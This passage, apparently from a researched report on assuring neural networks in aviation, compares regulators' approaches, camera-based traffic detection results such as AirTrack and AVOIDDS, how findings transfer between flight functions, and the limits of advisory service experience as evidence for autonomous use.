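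In practice, the two sides overlap more than the dispute suggests. Several of EASA's objectives concern the trained model directly, and EASA prefers applicants not to rely on the training software. One of the FAA's six characteristics, data completeness, concerns the data rather than the model's outputs. The committee behind ED-324 told the FAA's meeting that its approach is "performance-based".

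The committee's slides also describe a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. This description doesn't fit neural networks well. A sign detector that misses one image in ten is "correct" only in the sense that it meets its requirement. If the requirement doesn't cover the case where all the misses fall on the same few signs, a good development process and a good test score don't make the detector safe.

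The main disagreement is over how much a good process should count when tests can't reach the safety target. The answer depends on the assurance level. At DAL D, the required testing is short enough that tests of the finished model can provide most of the evidence. At DAL C, the 300,000 failure-free hours are feasible only with a large fleet or a simulator that the regulator trusts. At DAL B, most of the confidence would have to come from the process, and nobody has shown how to derive a probability of failure from how well a model's training was run.

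This is a good reason to keep DAL A and B closed to learned components for now, whichever side is right about ED-324. For DAL C and D, the FAA has the better argument about what should decide approval. Process evidence is necessary to show that the test results are valid, but it should not make up for poor or missing results.

However, a finished model has to be judged again after every update, because retraining it to fix one problem can worsen its performance elsewhere, as happened with TaxiNet. Flight hours collected with an old version are therefore only partial evidence for a new one. A manufacturer that retrained its network every year might never collect 300,000 hours on a single version, unless it kept the camera recordings and could replay them through each new network.

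## Do findings about one aviation function hold for another?

Most of the results described so far concern a single function, usually landing or taxiing. A failure mode, a test method or evidence that a regulator has accepted might also apply to another function, such as detecting other aircraft, but each depends on a different condition.

A failure mode carries over if its cause is present in the new function. Low sun can blind any forward-looking camera, so a developer who has seen it cause a runway detector to fail should also test a traffic detector for it. Low sun can't affect a network that takes a few numbers as input instead of images. The developer can use the earlier result to decide what to test, but not to predict how often the failure will occur.

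A test method can be used on another aviation function if the method's requirements are met there. Falsification, for example, needs a simulator and a safety requirement that a program can check.

Accepted evidence is the hardest to reuse, because it concerns one model with stated inputs, operating conditions and requirements. If any of these changes, the developer has to show that the evidence still applies. The developer may still be able to reuse procedures for checking labels or qualifying tools, but usually not a measured error rate.

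### Detecting other aircraft with a camera

Visual traffic detection uses much the same cameras and networks as runway detection, but for a very different task. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built by Daedalean, which also developed the landing prototype that the FAA flew in Florida. Ordinary software cuts each 12-megapixel image into tiles. A neural network then draws a box around each suspected aircraft and assigns it a category, such as helicopter or drone, and a confidence score. Tracking software links the boxes from one image to the next. The system can detect aircraft that carry no transponder, which existing collision avoidance equipment can't.

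The most detailed results come from *AirTrack* (Ghosh, Patrikar and colleagues, 2022), a similar system for small drones. It aligns each image with the previous one to cancel the camera's movement, then runs a detector. A second network tries to reject false detections. The researchers tested the system on recordings published by Amazon and on their own flights, including some in which a drone and a helicopter flew towards each other.

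| Measure | Second network off | Second network on |
|---|---|---|
| Share of detections that were real aircraft | 95% | 99% |
| Share of visible aircraft detected, per image | 48% | 46% |
| Share of encounters detected in time | 95% | 96% |
| False detections per image | 0.0111 | 0.0018 |

An encounter counts as detected in time if the system tracks the other aircraft for at least three seconds before it comes within 2,000 feet (610 metres). The system missed more than half of the aircraft in single images but only 4% of encounters, partly because it has many chances to detect the aircraft in each encounter. It made 0.0018 false detections per image, or about 65 an hour at 10 images per second. There would be fewer separate alarms if one cloud or building caused several false detections in a row.

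Detection depends heavily on the background. With the second network on, AirTrack detected 59% of aircraft above the horizon but only 36% of those below it, where fields and buildings clutter the image. Detection range differed similarly between two other studies. *A Novel Technique for Rejecting Non-Aircraft Artefacts* (James, Ford and Molloy, 2019) reports detecting a Cessna above the horizon at an average of 2,445 metres with no false alarms. *Below Horizon Aircraft Detection Using Deep Learning for Vision-Based Sense and Avoid* (2019) reports an average of 1,560 metres below the horizon, also with no false alarms. To avoid false alarms, that system had to find the aircraft in 31 consecutive images before raising an alarm. Requiring only 16 gave earlier detections but 48 false alarms an hour.

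The time available to avoid a collision depends on these ranges. The table is based on two light aircraft flying directly towards each other, each at 60 metres per second. Aerospace Testing International published the PilotEye figure in 2023, when the system was still in development.

| System | Detection range | Meaning of the figure | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PilotEye | 3,200 m | Published range for a Cessna 172 | 27 s |
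| James and colleagues, above the horizon | 2,445 m | Average, with no false alarms | 20 s |
| Learned detector, below the horizon | 1,560 m | Average, with no false alarms | 13 s |
| AirTrack | 700 m | At least 95% probability of tracking the aircraft | 6 s |

These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because many detections can come later than an average range but few can come later than a 95% range. Ghosh and colleagues compare AirTrack with an industry standard for small drones, which sets the required range according to the drone's speed and how fast it can turn. They conclude that AirTrack meets the standard for two of the five combinations of speed and turn rate they list. One of those two requires 703 metres, so the result for that combination depends on rounding.

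Aircraft type, weather and region also affect detection. For *AVOIDDS*, Smyers, Katz and colleagues (2023) made 72,000 images in the X-Plane simulator, divided equally among three aircraft types, six cloud conditions and four regions. They trained one network on 64,800 of these images and another on about 7,000 images of good daytime weather around Palo Alto. On separate test images, the two networks performed about equally well at Palo Alto, but the second did much worse in the other regions and in the late afternoon. Gaps in the training data caused the same kind of failure in landing and taxiing networks, so this failure mode carries over to detection.

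The effect of weather was less predictable. Both networks did worse in clear air than under most kinds of cloud. Smyers and colleagues suggest that a distant aircraft blends into the terrain when the air is clear, while clouds provide a pale background. A runway detector's operational design domain (ODD) often requires clear weather because runways are easier to find then. A developer who assumed that clear weather also makes traffic easier to detect would probably test too little in clear air.

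Both networks also detected the Boeing 737 more easily than the two smaller types. Nearly two-thirds of the images show an aircraft within 500 metres, or about four seconds away in the head-on example, so these results are weak evidence about early detection.

### From detection to avoidance

Smyers and colleagues then connected the first network to a conventional program that tells the aircraft to climb or descend. They simulated 8,640 encounters, all of which would have ended in a near miss if the aircraft had done nothing. A near miss meant passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

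Conditions with better image scores generally had fewer near misses, and late afternoon was the worst time of day on both measures. But the Boeing 737, the easiest type to detect, had a near-miss rate between those of the two smaller aircraft. Chakraborty and colleagues found a similar mismatch in taxiing, where the largest image errors could not be used to tell which starts led to the aircraft leaving the runway. Two teams working on different functions therefore both concluded that a developer has to test the whole system as well as the network. Together, their studies are better evidence of a general problem than either study alone.

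The simulator makes the task easier in one important way by supplying the other aircraft's exact position once the network detects it. A real system without a transponder signal would have to estimate the distance, and the tests don't include errors in that estimate.

### The cone and the helicopter

During Daedalean's work with EASA, a network trained to detect aircraft classified a traffic cone as a helicopter. Cima and colleagues show the mistake in a screenshot from an internal demonstration display. They present it as an example of what explanation methods can reveal, but write that one such method "could have helped" to explain why the network consistently detected cones as helicopters. Somebody therefore probably noticed the false detections on the display, and the team then looked for a cause.

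The likely cause is the training data, which included images of the Robinson R66. The R66's rotor sits on a tall pylon, which Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* also compares to the triangular shape of a cone. The network may have learned to associate this kind of triangle with helicopters. The resemblance doesn't prove this explanation, and Cima and colleagues report no experiment that tests it.

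Such an experiment would be fairly simple. Cima and colleagues describe a method in which a program moves a plain rectangle across an image and records how far the network's confidence falls at each position. If covering the pylon lowered confidence much more than covering the tail or cabin, the explanation would be more convincing. Retraining the network without R66 images would be a stronger test. If the retrained network still detected cones as helicopters, the pylon could not be the whole explanation.

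An image doesn't show an object's true size, so a cone 70 centimetres tall at 100 metres looks as tall as a 3.5-metre helicopter at 500 metres. Daedalean's design limits the harm with an ordinary rule that suppresses all traffic reports when the aircraft is less than 300 feet (91 metres) above the ground. Cima and colleagues rate a failure of this rule as major, because false alerts from objects on the ground would distract the crew during take-off or landing.

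Networks in other functions have also been misled by objects that share part of the target's appearance. Daedalean's landing prototype mistook a river with two bridges for a runway, and TaxiNet followed a marking at the side of the runway as if it were the centreline. The particular lookalikes don't carry over between functions. For example, cones are unlikely to confuse a runway detector. A developer can reuse the idea of testing with lookalikes but has to compile a new list for each function.

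### Differences between the functions

The table compares five functions. The severities are for an unnoticed error and depend on how the aircraft uses the output.

| Function | Input | Known geometry or other reference | Limits of the ODD | Closed loop | Severity | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | Camera images | Surveyed runway corners | Listed airports, approach paths, light and weather | If it steers the aircraft | Up to catastrophic in an automatic landing | Pilots, once they can see the runway |
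| Taxiing | Camera images | Painted centreline | Listed taxiways, light and weather | Yes | Hazardous or catastrophic if the aircraft taxis itself | A pilot can brake, if there is one |
| Traffic detection | Camera images | None for an unknown aircraft | Own aircraft's height, attitude and light, but not the traffic | If avoidance is automatic | Hazardous as advice, catastrophic if autonomous | Crew can confirm a detection but may not notice a miss |
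| Collision avoidance advice | A few numbers | Score tables that the network should reproduce | Ranges of numbers | Yes | Up to catastrophic | Pilot, with little time; none on some drones |
| Cruise level advice | A few numbers | Older algorithm that gives the right answer | Ranges of numbers | Only through the pilot | Minor | Pilot decides |

Residual checks work for runways, whose corners are surveyed, but not for an unknown aircraft, whose size and shape are not known in advance (geometry column). A Boeing 737, with a wingspan of about 36 metres, looks as wide at 3.3 km as an 11-metre Cessna does at 1 km. Almost any bounding box fits some aircraft at some distance, so a monitor has no mismatch to detect.

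AirTrack's network estimates the distance anyway, presumably by recognising what kind of aircraft it is. The median error stayed within 15% out to 1.5 km, but an unfamiliar type of aircraft might give much larger errors. Ghosh and colleagues also calculate the time to closest approach, which doesn't require the aircraft's size:

time = Δt / (√(a₂/a₁) − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the areas of the box in two images taken Δt seconds apart. Suppose the box keeps its proportions. If it grows from 10 to 11 pixels wide in one second, the aircraft is 10 seconds away. If the network measures 12 pixels instead of 11, the result is 5 seconds. If it measures 10, the aircraft doesn't appear to be approaching. The formula doesn't need the aircraft's wingspan, which is unknown, but it is very sensitive to pixel errors when the aircraft is small in the image, which is when an early warning would be most useful.

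A missing detection is also harder to recognise in traffic detection than on approach. On approach, the navigation system already has the runway's location, so a detector that finds nothing is obviously not working. In traffic detection, finding nothing is normal and usually correct. Cima and colleagues point out that an enlarged picture of an aircraft proves a detection was right, but that no equally clear evidence can show that the sky is empty. An output monitor that warns when the runway disappears from the detector's output therefore has no direct equivalent for an aircraft the network never detected.

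The operational design domain (ODD) is less bounded for traffic detection than for landing. A developer can list and survey the runways where a landing system will operate. Daedalean's ODD for traffic detection limits the aircraft's own height, pitch and roll and the position of the sun, but it can't set similar limits on what else is flying, which could be a balloon or a new type of drone.

Proofs were possible for ACAS Xu because its inputs are numerical. Cruise level advice also has numerical inputs, so success with either function is weak evidence that engineers could check a camera network as thoroughly.

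### Methods used for more than one function

Researchers have reused some test and monitoring methods from one function for another. The residual test for runway corners carried over from satellite navigation because surveyed corners, like satellites, have known positions. The test assumes that faults are independent, which is less accurate for runways because one mistake can displace several corners.

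Mathematical verifiers have transferred less completely between aviation functions. Reluplex could analyse the ACAS Xu networks, and its successor, Marabou, could analyse a taxiing network, because both kinds of network consist of the same simple operations. The analysis produced proofs for ACAS Xu, but for taxiing it found damaging disturbances without proving that the aircraft would stay on the taxiway.

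Automated searches for failures need a description of the test conditions. Moss and colleagues searched for missed runways by varying two numbers, approach angle and distance. *AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) presents a similar search that describes conditions in words, tested first on handwritten digits and then on AirTrack.

A language model chooses one word or phrase from each of five categories: time of day, cloud cover, background, season and weather. There are 1,440 combinations. An image generator produces the scene, and a program adds a moving aircraft whose path comes from a real recording. AirTrack then processes the images and either passes or fails. A statistical model learns which conditions tend to cause failures, and in a set fraction of the tests it overrides the language model's choice.

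Martin and colleagues could check the search on the digits because they had caused the failures themselves, by removing one digit, one colour or ten random pairs of digit and colour from the training data. The search worked best when the failures had a pattern, such as when one colour was missing. On AirTrack, it found failures faster than a version that overrode the language model with random choices.

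The AirTrack test is weaker evidence because nobody had a complete list of AirTrack's failures to compare with the results. A failure might also come from an unrealistic generated image rather than a weakness in AirTrack, since some combinations of conditions, such as a thunderstorm under a clear sky, are impossible. The method should also work for runway detection if the developer can generate realistic runway images and the failures follow some pattern. The conditions under which it found AirTrack failing would at most be suggestions for what to try.

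EASA and Daedalean used the same W-shaped development process for landing guidance in their first joint project and for traffic detection in their second. Cima and colleagues write that most of their conclusions apply to machine learning in general. This seems reasonable for tasks such as checking labels or comparing the trained model with the installed one. But a successful landing system doesn't necessarily reduce the number of encounters needed to test a traffic detector.

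None of these studies tests whether a result for one function predicts the result for another. A team could test this by training a runway detector and a traffic detector for the same camera, then adding the same haze, blur and darkness to both detectors' test images. If the same conditions caused the most failures in both, developers would have more reason to use one detector's weaknesses to plan tests of the other. The different effects of clear air suggest that the results would only partly match.

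### Does experience with advisory systems support critical uses?

Regulators and manufacturers want to start with learned components that only advise a pilot, and many hope that a good record will justify more critical uses later. Daedalean's plans follow this path. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight*, which mostly gives the company's own account, says that Daedalean is extending traffic detection to include avoidance manoeuvres, partly for aircraft without a pilot on board. The company has also flown traffic detection, landing guidance and navigation without GPS on one helicopter.

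Daedalean is targeting DAL C for the detection product. By 2025, the two regulators had completed two of four planned audits, and Daedalean expected certification by the end of that year. Its partner Avidyne had expected certification within months in 2023, so even the advisory version has taken longer than planned.

The same failure can be much more severe without a pilot to compensate. Cima and colleagues assess the system both with and without a pilot.

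| Failure of traffic detection | Advice to a pilot | Fully autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Announced loss, no threat nearby | Minor | Minor |
| Announced loss, threat nearby | Minor | Hazardous |
| Unannounced loss, no threat nearby | Major | Hazardous |
| Unannounced loss, threat nearby | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Unannounced false information | Major, or hazardous with a threat nearby | Catastrophic |

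As with Pai's sign detector, the ratings for the advisory system hold only if pilots keep their own lookout. The public version of the report omits the assurance levels for confidentiality, so it doesn't explain how a system with a hazardous failure condition, which usually requires DAL B, could qualify for DAL C.

Service experience includes fewer relevant trials than flight hours. Suppose 1,000 light aircraft carry an advisory traffic detector and each flies 200 hours a year. If an aircraft meets another on a collision course once in 1,000 hours, the fleet has 200 such encounters a year. Even if the detector misses none of them, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5% on its miss rate.

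An autonomous aircraft would need a far lower miss rate. If it encounters one threat per 1,000 hours, a target of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour allows one miss in a million encounters, assuming nothing else prevents the collision. Showing this would take three million encounters without a miss, which would take the same fleet 15,000 years.

Passing traffic isn't a fair substitute for aircraft on a collision course in detection trials, although it is much more common and would supply more trials. An aircraft on a straight collision course stays in almost the same direction as seen from the other aircraft, so it hardly moves against a distant background. Passing traffic moves across the scene and may be easier to detect.

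The record would also be incomplete. Pilots notice false alarms, but an aircraft that both they and the network miss may never be recorded. If pilots caught nine out of ten of the aircraft that the network missed, the network would miss ten times as many as the incident reports showed. A developer could find many of the misses by checking the network's detections against transponder signals, but this would work only for aircraft with transponders, and the camera is most needed for aircraft without them.

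Some experience with one function carries over to another. Recordings from service show how often haze, low sun and unusual backgrounds occur, and can reveal new lookalikes. Developers can replay them through a later network. Daedalean had collected 1.2 million images from about 7,000 encounters by 2023, according to Aerospace Testing International, and a fleet could collect far more. Years of use would also show how often the cameras and computers fail. If several functions share a camera, its failure record applies to all of them, but one dirty lens could also disable them all.

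The network's failure rate no longer applies if the developer retrains the network or uses it in different conditions. A record built with a pilot on board also can't show how the aircraft would behave without one. For these reasons, a good record in an advisory role doesn't by itself justify a critical use, though starting with advisory systems is a sensible way to find failures. A good record is better support for a small step, such as from DAL D to DAL C within one function, than for a step from advice to full autonomy or from traffic detection to landing.

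Developers could learn more from an advisory fleet by running the planned avoidance function in the background. The function would record the manoeuvre it would have chosen without flying it, and engineers could compare that choice with what the other aircraft did. This would test the critical function itself on real encounters. The test would not cover closed-loop behaviour, because the aircraft would not make the turn or climb that changes what the camera records next.
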